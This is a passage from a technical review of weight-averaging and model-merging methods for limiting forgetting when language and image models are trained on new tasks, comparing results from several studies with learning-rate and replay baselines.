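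In the four-stretch example, skipping the final merge would leave the model at 79% of the full distance instead of 66%. Lookahead has a similar problem. If a run stops between merges, the fast weights are left in a noisy position, so the developer should release the slow weights or do one last merge.

### Optimiser state and numerical precision

Most optimisers store information about past gradients, and a merge changes the weights but not that information. The developer can keep it, interpolate it along with the weights, or reset it. Zhang and colleagues compared these options for momentum on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Final accuracy was 95.15% with the momentum kept, 95.16% with it interpolated and 94.91% with it reset. Keeping it is simplest, and resetting it is even less suitable when merges are only a few steps apart, because the momentum has no time to build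 up. Kleiman and colleagues kept Adam's running averages across merges and reset them only when a new task began.

Frequent merges, like slow EMAs, need 32-bit weights because each change is small. Many training programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights and make a 16-bit copy for the calculations. The merge has to change the master copy, because the next optimiser step would overwrite a merge made only in the 16-bit copy.

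For LoRA adapters, the exact merge described earlier would enlarge the adapter while the model is still training. Kleiman and colleagues instead averaged the two factors separately and compared the result with the exact average at three merges. The separate average did at least as well on the losses they measured, so its error seems tolerable in that setting, though three merges are little evidence.

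### When to refresh the reference

By default, SFA takes a new reference at the start of each task, so it protects whatever the model can do at that point. A developer who cares most about one ability can keep an older reference through several tasks, but the merges then pull the model away from anything it has learned since that checkpoint.

Kleiman and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B, using a checkpoint that had just learned to classify Amazon reviews as the reference. Keeping that reference through two further tasks, instead of refreshing it, raised the final Amazon score by 3.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3.1 across three runs, but lowered the score on the next task, classifying Yahoo questions, by 1.8 points. The two versions also used different strengths (0.5 for the kept reference and 0.25 for the refreshed one), so the choice of reference may not explain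 the whole difference.

When training data changes gradually, with no clear boundary between tasks, the developer can merge every C steps and refresh the reference every A steps. If A equals C, the update is the same as Lookahead's. A larger A keeps the model near each reference for longer. On sequences of 20 image tasks, Kleiman and colleagues got better results from refreshing at the task boundaries than on a fixed schedule. This may be because a model that has just finished a task is a better reference than one that is halfway through.

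### Memory and time

SFA and Lookahead each need an extra copy of the weights, which raised peak GPU memory from 83.3 to about 89.7 gibibytes when Kleiman and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-1.7B. With LoRA, the extra copy contains only the adapter, which took 20 mebibytes for the 14-billion-parameter model. SFA needs its reference copy only at merges, so that copy can also stay in main memory between merges.

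The merges take almost no time. One SFA merge of all the weights in Qwen3-1.7B took about 9 milliseconds, compared with 13 milliseconds for Lookahead, which also copies the slow weights back into the working weights. Over a sequence of four tasks, with 16 or 17 merges, SFA's merges took about 0.14% of the training loop's running time. Even merging after every update took only 1.2% for SFA and 1.6% for Lookahead.

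## Tests on language models that start from the same checkpoint

Kleiman and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the averaging procedures on language models. In their Math-to-Law test, they took a Qwen3-1.7B checkpoint already trained on mathematics and trained it on law for about 740 updates. They measured retention on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and adaptation on three law tasks. Every method started from the same checkpoint, so differences in the results come from the method or from chance. Merges of public models, such as those that Harmon and colleagues tested, lack this control because other groups chose how to train the models.

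The table gives average scores over three runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| EMA, β = 0.999 | 72.48 | 87.25 |
| Endpoint interpolation, α = 0.5 | 72.25 | 88.47 |
| SFA | About the same as endpoint interpolation | 90.42 |

The EMA and the endpoint interpolation scored similarly, as we would expect, because by the earlier calculation the EMA is about 40% of the way to the finished model and the interpolation is halfway. The EMA scored slightly higher in mathematics and 1.2 points lower in law, which is consistent with its being less far along. Bias correction would have put the same EMA about three quarters of the way to the finished model, where we would expect higher law scores and lower mathematics scores.

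The gap in law is therefore no reason to prefer either procedure. By the same calculation, lowering the decay from 0.999 to about 0.9986 would bring the EMA to the halfway point too.

Distance explains less of SFA's advantage. With four merges and a total strength of one half, the calculation puts SFA about 57% of the way to the finished model. The extra distance should raise the law score but lower the mathematics score somewhat. Instead, SFA scored 1.95 points higher on law than the endpoint interpolation, with an equal mathematics score. This agrees with the first version of Kleiman and colleagues' paper, posted in January 2025, which reported that averaging during training consistently beat merging only at the end.

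### Halving the learning rate

SFA also makes the model's weights change less during training, and lowering the learning rate can do the same without averaging. Kleiman and colleagues tested this with five seeds.

| Method | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training at half the learning rate | 71.18 | 90.07 |
| SFA | 71.83 | 90.18 |

SFA leads by 0.65 points in mathematics, which is fewer than nine of the 1,319 questions in the full GSM8K test, and by 0.11 points in law. The lead was absent in the two seeds that Kleiman and colleagues had specified in advance. Those seeds deserve extra weight because researchers who have already seen some results can unintentionally choose settings that suit those runs. Two seeds are too few to prove that the methods are equal. But any advantage SFA has over a halved learning rate in this test is small, and plain training also achieves most of SFA's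 lead over endpoint interpolation in law.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the law loss is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others, and that plain gradient descent runs without noise at a constant learning rate. In each direction, training covers a fraction 1 − e^(−c) of the distance to the minimum, where c is the product of the learning rate, the curvature and the number of steps. Halving the learning rate halves c, while endpoint interpolation at α = 0.5 halves the fraction, whatever the curvature. The table uses c = 10 for a steep direction and c = 0.2 for a shallow one.

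| Method | Distance covered, steep direction | Distance covered, shallow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full learning rate | 100% | 18% |
| Half learning rate | 99% | 10% |
| SFA, four merges, total strength 0.5 | 83% | 12% |
| Endpoint interpolation, α = 0.5 | 50% | 9% |

Errors in steep directions raise the law loss most. In those directions, endpoint interpolation gives up a quarter of the possible reduction in loss. SFA gives up only about 3%, because the model relearns most of what each merge removes. The halved learning rate gives up almost nothing. In shallow directions, the three methods limit the model's movement by similar amounts. A lower learning rate therefore mainly prevents movement that would have helped little with the new task.

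The same calculation shows that endpoint interpolation could do better if a steep direction for law also damages mathematics. In that case, halving the learning rate gives hardly any protection, while interpolation undoes half of the movement. The measured mathematics scores are consistent with this, at 72.25 for interpolation and 71.18 for the halved rate, although the first average covers three runs and the second covers five.

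A lower learning rate also has the advantage of needing no second copy of the weights. Finding the right rate takes more training runs, but so does tuning SFA.

### Llama 2-7B, replay and adapters

The case for merging during training looks stronger on Llama 2-7B, an older language model, where SFA kept far more mathematical ability than endpoint interpolation with α = 0.25. That interpolation gives the predecessor three quarters of the weight, so by the quadratic formula it should have only about 6% of the finished model's damage. A large loss of mathematical ability therefore suggests a barrier between the two models, like the one between OpenThinker3 and its predecessor.

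SFA's more frequent merges may avoid such a barrier, but so might a lower learning rate, because training would then never jump between two distant models. SFA's better results than endpoint interpolation on Llama 2-7B are therefore good evidence against relying on a single merge at the end, but weaker evidence that SFA is better than training with a lower learning rate.

Kleiman and colleagues also compared SFA with replay. The two methods scored 78.4 and 78.8, which is too close to show that either is better, and using both raised the score to 79.8. A gain from combining them is plausible, because replay includes the old task in the gradients, whereas SFA only limits how far the model moves. Someone who has a few hundred old examples can use both.

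Other experiments by Kleiman and colleagues used LoRA adapters on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They included *AIMMerging* (2025), a method that times its merges using signals from the training run instead of setting the interval beforehand. The *AIMMerging* paper's own experiments include a model trained on all the tasks at once as an upper bound. Comparing against this model shows how much of the error comes from learning the tasks in sequence and how much would remain even with all the data available together.

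Chance can easily hide small differences between methods in adapter tests. The standard deviation in the 14-billion-parameter test described earlier was 3.1 points. With that much variation, the average of three runs has an uncertainty of about 1.8 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish methods that differ by one point.

### When a lower learning rate is not enough

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also supports the idea that smaller steps reduce forgetting. It fine-tuned models from a fixed checkpoint at different learning rates and found that lower rates better preserved the features learned in pretraining. The paper's explanation is that the loss and the drift in those features respond differently to step size, so smaller steps can achieve the same progress with less drift. It recommends the smallest fine-tuning rate that doesn't hurt performance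 on the new data.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tested a fixed small learning rate, which earlier work had recommended, and found that it severely reduced performance on the new task. The paper's method, FINCH, takes smaller steps when the loss on the current batch is high, because the risk of forgetting is greater then, and larger steps as the model gets closer to the new data. A low constant rate is therefore only one way to train gently, and a poorly chosen rate makes a weak baseline. Halving the rate worked well in Math-to-Law, but could make it too low or too high elsewhere.

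The clearest result in favour of endpoint interpolation comes from *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models to new domains. Its developers tried to add domain knowledge through continued pretraining, followed by post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve tasks. They tested lower learning rates, LoRA and shorter training schedules on the same data. After post-training, none of these models beat a model that had skipped continued pretraining, either in the target domain or in general ability.

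Interpolation did better, and with a suitable mixing weight it recovered most of the general ability lost during continued pretraining. When the continued pretraining was strong enough, the merged model also finished post-training ahead of the model that had skipped continued pretraining, both in the target domain and in general ability. The developers found this second result more surprising. It suggests that training cautiously may be a mistake for a developer who plans to merge, because merging requires a finished model that has learned a lot.

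The bowl-shaped loss above doesn't predict this result. Under that loss, interpolation and a lower learning rate move the weights by nearly the same amount in shallow directions, and the lower rate does better in steep ones. One possible reason for the difference is that Kleiman and colleagues tested their models straight after law training, whereas the *Thomson* developers compared theirs after another round of training. Post-training may restore some of the domain ability weakened by merging, as long as the merged model still has most of the underlying knowledge.

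The merge may also have looked better partly because tuning α takes much less compute than tuning a learning rate, especially in continued pretraining. That is still a real advantage for someone with the same budget.

### Replay and Reptile in continued pretraining

Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, studied much longer training. They trained models with about 99 million to 6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. Replay examples made up 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch. Some runs also used Reptile, which here is the Lookahead update with α = 0.1, applied every 500 batches.

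The reason for using Reptile is that it should make gradients from different batches agree. If B₁ to B_k are the batches between two merges, and g₁ to g_k are their gradients, Reptile approximately minimises

sum over i of [L(B_i) − η · (sum over j < i of g_i · g_j)]

where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. A positive dot product means that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other. If every batch is new French text, however, the formula contains no gradients from English, and the model gains nothing directly from agreement between French batches when it comes to remembering English. With replay, the batches contain both languages, so the argument applies to old and new text together. The derivation also assumes small steps, and 500 updates between merges stretch that assumption.

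Abbes and colleagues report that replay and Reptile both help, and that combining 50% replay with Reptile leads to the least forgetting at every model size. The losses they report support replay more clearly than Reptile. The table shows results for the 6-billion-parameter model, with the loss on English in the first two columns (lower is better).

| Method | English, right after English training | English, at the end | Increase | German, at the end |
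|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Reptile | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| 25% replay | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 50% replay | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 50% replay and Reptile | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

The runs had very different English losses before any training on French. Replay and Reptile were evidently already in use during the English stage, where replay gave the model extra practice on English and Reptile changed how it trained. The models with Reptile finished with lower English loss because they began the French stage with lower English loss. During the French stage, their English loss rose more than that of the corresponding models without Reptile.

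In the 560-million-parameter model, English loss rose by 0.90 both with and without Reptile. In the 1-billion-parameter model, Reptile cut the rise from 0.70 to 0.20, but it also left the model worse at each new language right after learning it, with a loss of 1.78 instead of 1.60 on French and 2.12 instead of 2.00 on German. A lower learning rate would also reduce both forgetting and learning. The comparison has no run at a lower learning rate, so it can't separate the benefit of averaging from that of smaller overall steps. Such a run is particularly important here because Reptile kept only a tenth of the weight change from each stretch of training.

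Combining Reptile with replay did not always reduce forgetting. With 50% replay alone, the 1-billion-parameter model's loss rose by 0.20 on English and 0.06 on French. Adding Reptile raised both increases to 0.30.

On three English benchmarks of common sense and medical knowledge, the 6-billion-parameter model averaged 69.3% after plain training, 71.1% with Reptile, 75.5% with 25% replay and 76.8% with both. These gains are useful to someone choosing a complete training recipe from the start, but they are much weaker evidence about what to do next with an existing model, because it's too late to improve its English stage.

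Abbes and colleagues extended the 1-billion-parameter experiment to Arabic and Japanese. Models trained with plain training or Reptile alone got considerably worse at the earlier languages as more languages were added, while models trained with replay retained those languages well. We would expect this of Reptile, because its reference weights move along with training.

Replay accounts for most of the extra computation, and Reptile adds almost none. For each new token, training with 25% replay takes about 1.33 times as much computation as plain training, and training with 50% replay takes twice as much as plain training. In the scaling analysis, using 25% replay was a better use of computation than increasing the model's size, but raising replay from 25% to 50% was not.

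### Branch-and-Merge

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) introduced Branch-and-Merge, an earlier method that combines averaging with replay in a different way to teach mainly English models a new language. A developer divides the new data into slices and trains two copies of the current model, one on each of the first two slices. The average of the two copies becomes the starting point for the next pair, and this continues until the data runs out. This is a kind of feedback averaging, but each average includes only the two new models, without their predecessor.

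Alexandrov and colleagues argue that each copy's change in weights contains a useful part, which the copies share, and a random error. Averaging K copies reduces the typical error by a factor of √K if the errors are independent. When the copies train in parallel, the model also takes fewer successive steps, so it moves less overall. In their view, lowering the learning rate reduces how far the model moves but doesn't improve the quality of the change.

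That contrast is too sharp, because a lower learning rate also leaves less noise in the weights. A larger batch does something even closer to Branch-and-Merge. If each slice were just one batch, and the optimiser were plain gradient descent, averaging the two copies would give

θ − η(g₁ + g₂)/2

which is exactly one ordinary step on the two batches together. With longer slices the copies follow separate paths, and the equivalence no longer holds. Still, training with twice the batch size at an unchanged learning rate would be a natural control, since it also halves the number of successive steps while using all the data.

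Alexandrov and colleagues taught Bulgarian or German to two open language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For Bulgarian, they divided the data into eight slices and ran four rounds of training and merging. They included English replay, but had to guess at a suitable mixture because neither model's original training data was public. They measured forgetting mainly by prediction error on unseen English documents. English benchmarks would have been less reliable because the replay mixture contained instruction examples, which could raise benchmark scores even as the model forgot other things.

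Branch-and-Merge matched the average Bulgarian score of standard training to within 0.05% on Mistral-7B with randomly divided data slices. Overall, Alexandrov and colleagues found that it greatly reduced forgetting and offered a better trade-off than lower learning rates or LoRA. This is evidence that averaging can help beyond keeping weight updates small. They chose the baseline's learning rate with some care, using earlier work and initial experiments.

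In the most striking test of Branch-and-Merge, a Llama-3-8B model trained with the method beat Meta's instruction-tuned version by 10.9% in Bulgarian and 1.3% in English. This result is less informative about averaging because the two models had also received different training data. A model trained on tens of billions of tokens of Bulgarian should be better at Bulgarian however its developers combine the weights.

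### How to set up a fair comparison

Comparisons of these methods should start every run from the same saved checkpoint and test that checkpoint on the old abilities before training. Scores from the end of training alone would have hidden the different starting points in the Reptile experiment. The choice of checkpoint also matters. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, lowering the learning rate late in pretraining leaves the model in a region where the loss is more sharply curved, which makes it forget more during fine-tuning. A method may therefore help one checkpoint much more than another of the same size and architecture.

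The plain baseline's learning rate needs as much tuning as the averaging method. A reasonable first sweep would include the usual rate and a half, a quarter and a tenth of it, all with the same data and number of updates. If the best rate is at the edge of this range, the sweep should go further. A well-tuned baseline matters most for Lookahead and other averages with a moving reference. For continued pretraining, the *Thomson* experiments suggest adding a control that skips the continued training and goes straight to post-training. If that model does better at both the old and new abilities, there is no need to reduce forgetting, because the continued training can be skipped.

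Two methods often can't be ranked when each is tested at only one setting. In Math-to-Law, the halved learning rate scored 1.6 points higher than endpoint interpolation on law and 1.1 points lower on mathematics. With a larger α, interpolation might have matched that law score and kept more mathematics than the halved rate did, or it might have kept less. A researcher can find out by plotting mathematics scores against law scores, with one curve for many values of α and another for many learning rates. If one curve has higher mathematics scores at every law score, that method is better over the whole range. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much new ability the developer needs.

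The setting to vary is the total merge strength for SFA, the decay for an EMA, and the proportion of old examples for replay. Some settings take much less computation to test than others, so it helps to report how many values were tried for each method and how much computation the search took. The best result from twenty attempts will usually benefit more from luck than the best from three.

Developers can also combine these methods, and testing them together is more useful than only comparing them. Endpoint interpolation requires no more training, so a developer can apply it to every run in the learning-rate sweep. Suppose one plain run scores 71 in mathematics and 90 in law. If interpolation applied to a run with a higher learning rate gives 73 and 90, and no plain run at any learning rate does as well, then averaging has produced a result that lowering the learning rate could not.

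To measure small differences, researchers should run each method with the same several seeds. If both methods see the data in the same order, subtracting their scores seed by seed removes some of the variation they share. Researchers should choose the methods, settings and number of seeds before looking at the final runs. Two such runs are unlikely to be enough for a difference as small as the 0.65 points between SFA and the halved learning rate. A researcher can estimate the required number from the variation in the first few runs, then do that many new runs.

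## Long sequences of tasks

Many developers continue training a model more than once. By the twentieth round, they have to protect the original model's abilities and those learned in the nineteen earlier rounds, and every merge affects all of them. How much of these abilities the model keeps depends on which model each round starts from and which model the developer merges the result with.

### How much of each update remains

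Let u_t be the change in the weights that training on task t produces, and let θ_t be the model after the merge that follows. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* compares three ways to merge. In EMA-merge, training starts from the previous merged model, and the developer mixes the result with that same model:

θ_t = (1−α)θ_{t−1} + α(θ_{t−1} + u_t) = θ_{t−1} + α · u_t

Each merge keeps a fraction α of the latest update, and later merges don't shrink it again. However, they do shrink the share of the result that comes from the model trained on each task. With α = 0.5 and five tasks, the result is one half the model trained on the fifth task, one quarter the model trained on the fourth, and so on, with 1/32 left for the original. These shares understate how much of the early updates remains, because each trained model already contains the merges before it.

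ZeroShot-merge trains a fresh copy of the original model on each task and mixes it into the running merged model. Early updates fade, with the k-th most recent update keeping a share of α(1−α)^(k−1). Finetune-merge trains from the previous merged model but always mixes the result with the original model, so the k-th most recent update keeps a share of α^k.

A shadow EMA that runs across task boundaries also behaves differently, because the working weights keep every update in full. If the decay halves the share of an old copy over one task, and the weights reach their new position at the very start of each task, the average contains 1 − 0.5^k of the k-th most recent update. The table gives calculated shares after five tasks, with α = 0.5 for the merges.

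| Procedure | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA-merge | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| ZeroShot-merge | 3% | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| Finetune-merge | 3% | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| Shadow EMA | 97% | 94% | 88% | 75% | 50% |

The second and third rows match only because α is 0.5. With α = 0.1, ZeroShot-merge keeps 10% of the last update and 7% of the first, while Finetune-merge keeps 10% of the last update, 1% of the one before it, and almost nothing of earlier ones.

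The share of a task's update that a model keeps can differ from the share of the ability it keeps. The shadow EMA keeps nearly all of the first task's update, but it also keeps most of the damage that tasks 2, 3 and 4 did to performance on the first task. Later training can also restore what a merge removed, particularly if it includes replay.

The procedures also differ in how well they protect the original model. If every update has the same length and direction, EMA-merge moves the model another α of an update away from the original with each task, without limit. Its reference, like Lookahead's, moves during training. ZeroShot-merge never moves the model more than one full update away, and Finetune-merge levels off at α/(1−α) of an update, which is one update at α = 0.5 and about a ninth of one at α = 0.1. That limit protects the original model, but it also restricts how much the model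 can change to learn twenty new tasks.

### Merging before-and-after weights

Hickok tested EMA-merge under the name "sequential merging". He pretrained a vision transformer, a type of image model, on 600 image classes, then trained it on up to 20 tasks of six new classes each. By default, each batch contained one replayed example for every new one, so the experiments measure what merging adds to replay.

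Sequential merging performed about as well as an EMA updated at every step. Both beat parallel merging, which trains a separate copy of the original model on each task and combines all the updates at the end. When the model had to choose among the classes of every task, parallel merging was competitive after two tasks but about five points behind after twenty. One likely reason is that a plain average of twenty separate updates keeps only 5% of each. Hickok tuned the share of each update that was kept and used a merging method designed to reduce conflicts between updates, but the gap still grew with the number of tasks.

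The tie between sequential merging and the EMA is less surprising given that this EMA replaced the working weights at the end of each task. Like merging, it therefore added a reduced version of each update to the previous model, and later averaging didn't shrink that update again. The result provides little evidence about a shadow EMA that runs without interruption through all twenty tasks.

A developer can tune α without retraining, as with a single endpoint interpolation, but only for the latest task. Changing α for task 3 after the model has learned task 20 would change the starting point of all seventeen later tasks, so the developer would have to train on them again.

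The table shows average accuracy over 20 tasks at different levels of replay.

| Replayed examples per new example | No merging | Sequential merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.25 | 71.1% | 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 63.8% | 66.1% |

Merging added roughly two points at every level of replay, and merging with half the replay beat full replay without merging. A severe cut in replay lowered the score by about ten points with or without merging, a loss that merging could not make up for. Hickok swept the learning rate throughout, so a badly chosen rate is less likely to explain the gain than in many such comparisons.

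He also tested a separate phase of pure replay after each task. With 35% of the usual replay, accuracy was 72.0% with neither the extra phase nor merging, 73.1% with the extra phase alone, 73.5% with merging alone and 73.8% with both. Full replay without merging also scored 73.8%.

In a second setting that also tested the 600 original classes, merging with full replay improved accuracy mostly on the twenty new tasks, from 58.5% to 59.8%. Accuracy on the original classes rose only from 59.7% to 59.9%. These figures are averages over three ways of dividing the classes into tasks, with no measure of spread, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

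### Twenty updates to an image-and-text model

In 2024, *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* tested its three merging schemes on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It updated the model 20 times, with the same limited computing budget each time. New examples, examples from earlier updates and original pretraining data each made up about a third of the training mixture. The mixing coefficients were 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. With higher coefficients, the model retained more and learned less, so the coefficient is evidently the old model's share, which puts α between 0.05 and 0.15.

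Plain fine-tuning learned the most but lost a good deal of the model's general ability. EMA-merge and ZeroShot-merge learned somewhat less, but they scored clearly above the original model on held-out datasets during the first updates and stayed slightly above it to the end. The other methods had worse trade-offs. LoRA's gains in retention came with roughly proportional losses in learning, and elastic weight consolidation retained a lot but learned very little. A larger computing budget improved the balance between learning and retention with merging, but not with plain fine-tuning.

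By the formulas above, with α = 0.1, EMA-merge keeps 10% of the first update after 20 updates, while ZeroShot-merge keeps 1.4%. Their similar performance despite this difference suggests that replay accounted for much of EMA-merge's performance, or that the updates had a lot in common, so that later ones also included what the model had learned from the early tasks. Hickok's later results favour starting each task from the merged model rather than from the original model, which is where parallel merging and ZeroShot-merge start.

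The guide also reduced forgetting without averaging, by lowering the peak learning rate from one task to the next as if a single long schedule covered the whole sequence. Forgetting fell greatly, and the model learned nearly as much. EMA-merge with a constant α keeps the same share of every update, so a developer who uses it could lower α over the sequence to reduce forgetting, and should include a declining learning rate among the baselines.

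### Averaging when the task doesn't change

Gains on a sequence of tasks may come from smoothing as well as retention. Two studies separate these effects by also training without changing the task.

Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and Van de Weijer (2023), in *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles*, trained image classifiers on a stream of small batches, with old images available only from a limited replay store. They kept a shadow EMA with β = 0.99. As a control, they trained with the same memory and computation on images from all classes in random order. The table shows how many percentage points the EMA added to final accuracy, for plain replay and for a stronger version that trains repeatedly on altered copies of the images.

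| Dataset | Plain replay, tasks in sequence | Control | Stronger replay, tasks in sequence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 4.1 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 10.1 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 7.6 |

Averaging helped a lot even when there were no old tasks to protect. On the 20-task sequences, the control gained between about half and four fifths as much as the sequence did, and on CIFAR-10 it gained at least as much. Subtracting the control's gain from the sequence's gives only a rough estimate of how much averaging reduced forgetting, because the models started from different accuracies. Still, the ten-point gain on Mini-ImageNet, taken alone, probably overstates that reduction.

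The EMA had a larger effect during training than at the end, which matters for a model that people use while it is still learning. When a new task begins, accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply and then recovers, a pattern known as the stability gap. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured it with a worst-case score, which combines accuracy on the current task with the lowest accuracy each earlier task fell to after the model had learned it. For the stronger replay method on CIFAR-10, the EMA raised this score from 28.2% to 60.5%, while final accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 67.3%.

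The average's performance also peaked temporarily partway through new tasks. A model trained on tasks in order tends to assign too many images to the latest task. Soon after a switch, the average is still biased towards the previous task, which temporarily offsets the growing bias towards the new one. At the peak, the bias almost disappeared, but most of it had returned by the end of the task. A developer who evaluates the average only at task boundaries will miss these peaks.

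The best decay depends on how quickly the data changes. On CIFAR-100, raising the decay β from 0.99 to 0.999 improved plain replay from 14.0% to 18.3%, but lowered the stronger method from 35.4% to 31.2%. A decay of 0.995 did well with both.

Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, removed the change of task in a different way. They split a dataset into chunks with the same mixture of classes and trained on one chunk at a time, without going back. On CIFAR-100, an image classifier reached 73.7% accuracy when it trained on all the data together. With DER++, a well-regarded replay method, accuracy was 63.4% when the data came in ten chunks and 53.0% when it came in ten tasks with different classes. About half of the total loss in accuracy therefore occurred without any change of task. On a second dataset, the share was 47%.

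Forgetting caused this loss too. With plain training on 50 chunks, the model learned each chunk's training images perfectly, but its accuracy on them soon fell to about its accuracy on images it had never seen. The model still accumulated some knowledge, since its accuracy on unseen images rose as more chunks arrived. Of the established methods for reducing forgetting, only replay methods did better than plain training, and only on very small chunks, where the stored images made up a large part of the available data.

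Lee and Storkey saved the weights at the end of each chunk and evaluated the plain mean of all the copies so far. With the smallest chunks, averaging raised accuracy by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.2 on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 on Tiny ImageNet. The averaged model also retained information about the training images of old chunks for longer, so the gain came at least partly from retention. Smoothing and retention are hard to tell apart here because, when every chunk has the same distribution, whatever is peculiar to the latest chunk is noise relative to the others.

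In these tests, the plain mean matched or beat an EMA of the same copies at nearly every chunk size. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-100, where a uniform average over all of training reduced the stronger replay method from 27.6% to 17.3%, probably because it included weights from the earliest steps, when the network had barely learned anything. A long average works only if every copy in it is a good model, and Lee and Storkey averaged only copies that had already trained for at least 50 passes over a chunk.

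The gains mostly carried over to sequences with different tasks, where the plain mean improved four established methods by 6 to 12 points on average. The size of the gain depended heavily on the test. With plain replay on Tiny ImageNet, averaging raised accuracy from 31.7% to 46.7% when the model was given each image's task, but only from 8.4% to 12.3% when it had to choose among all the classes. In two cases where it had to choose among all the classes, the averaged model was worse than the final one. Lee and Storkey recommend testing both models and keeping the better one, which requires no extra training.

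### Knowledge that only one task taught

The chunks in Lee and Storkey's experiment all contained the same classes, so averaging could reinforce what they had in common. Merging is much less reliable for knowledge that appears in only one task. Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) showed this in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, using artificial clues that they could control exactly. They took an image classifier already trained on CIFAR-100 and trained it further on the same pictures, with a small coloured patch added to the top-left corner of half of them. The patch's colour indicated the correct class. They then trained the classifier on pictures with a different clue, a patch of black-and-white noise in the bottom-right corner.

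The table shows the accuracy of mixtures of the two models, where α is the share of the second.

| α | Pictures with the colour patch | Pictures with the noise patch | Pictures with no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| 0.4 | 85.2% | 62.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.7 | 71.1% | 73.6% | 62.7% |
| 0.9 | 66.5% | 95.5% | 62.4% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 99.3% | 62.1% |

A model that ignores the patches scores about 62%, so a score near that level means the model can no longer use the clue. No mixture in the table kept most of both clues. At α = 0.4, the mixture could barely use the noise patch, although the quadratic formula for endpoint interpolation predicts that it would keep 64% of what the model learned in the second round. Moving back from α = 1 to 0.9 recovered only 1.5 points on the colour patch. Yet the mixtures were slightly better than either model at recognising ordinary pictures,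 an ability both models shared.

When both rounds used the *same* colour patch, merging did no harm, and an equal mixture of the two successive models scored 98.9%. When Hess and colleagues trained two copies in parallel from the pretrained model, the equal mixture scored 96.7%. With different patches, an equal mixture of the parallel models scored 65.0% on the colour patch, compared with 79.7% for successive models. This agrees with Hickok's finding that merging works better along a single line of training.

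The experiment used a small network and a very artificial kind of knowledge, and large language models may store facts in a way that survives merging better. But over a long sequence of tasks, a developer who uses α = 0.1 may find that something taught in only one round never becomes usable. Replaying old examples in later rounds can prevent this, because several finished models then share the knowledge. A general benchmark could easily miss the problem, since shared abilities hold up or improve. Developers should test a few narrow things that each round taught, as well as broad ability.

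### When to merge within each task

Kleiman and colleagues trained a vision transformer without replay on a sequence of 20 tasks of five classes each, drawn from either Food-101, a set of pictures of dishes, or CIFAR-100. Each SFA merge gave the reference a weight of one half. In their two-stage language tests, merging several times during the new task worked well. Here, the best schedules merged only twice per task, first after 98% of the training on Food-101 or 96% on CIFAR-100, and again at the end.

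The learning curves suggest that early merges came too soon. Accuracy on a new set of dishes kept rising through much of the training on that set, and each late merge produced a visible jump in accuracy on earlier tasks.

These schedules beat plain training and a single equal merge at the end of each task. Part of that advantage could come from stronger merging, because two equal merges shrink nearly all of the task's update to a quarter of its size, while one shrinks it to half. Kleiman and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by varying the strength of the single merge, which still did worse. A little training between two merges therefore seems to help, perhaps because it repairs the damage the first merge did to performance on the new task.

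Replay methods remained hard to outperform. One of them, CLS-ER, combines replay with two running averages of the weights, one fast and one slow. On Food-101, SFA with no stored images came close to CLS-ER with a small number of them. On CIFAR-100, SFA matched the stronger versions of CLS-ER only when it also used replay.

Preserving performance on old tasks over a long sequence can also leave a model too rigid to learn new ones. Weight Space Consolidation, a 2025 method, addresses this by resetting some weights to earlier values to make learning easier and averaging weights to provide stability.

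Kleiman and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on a sequence of four text-classification tasks. When both methods used the same learning rate, SFA's final average was 10.3 points higher than plain training's. As in Math-to-Law, a better learning rate left SFA with only a small lead. With the best of three rates for each method, SFA reached 78.4% and plain training 77.4%, and SFA was ahead in only two of the three runs.

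SFA still forgot less at those settings, losing 2.8 points on earlier tasks compared with 4.7 for plain training. Since the final averages were so close, plain training must have learned each task slightly better at first. The choice then depends on whether the developer cares more about the oldest tasks or the newest.

The order of the tasks also matters. With adapters on the 14-billion-parameter model, SFA averaged 79.9% in each of two orders. In the second order, plain training reached 79.0% and replay 79.6%, so there was little forgetting to prevent. SFA's clearest advantage there was on the first task, where its accuracy was 97.4% after training on all four, compared with 94.8% to 95.9% for the other methods.

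## Keeping refusals and general ability through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

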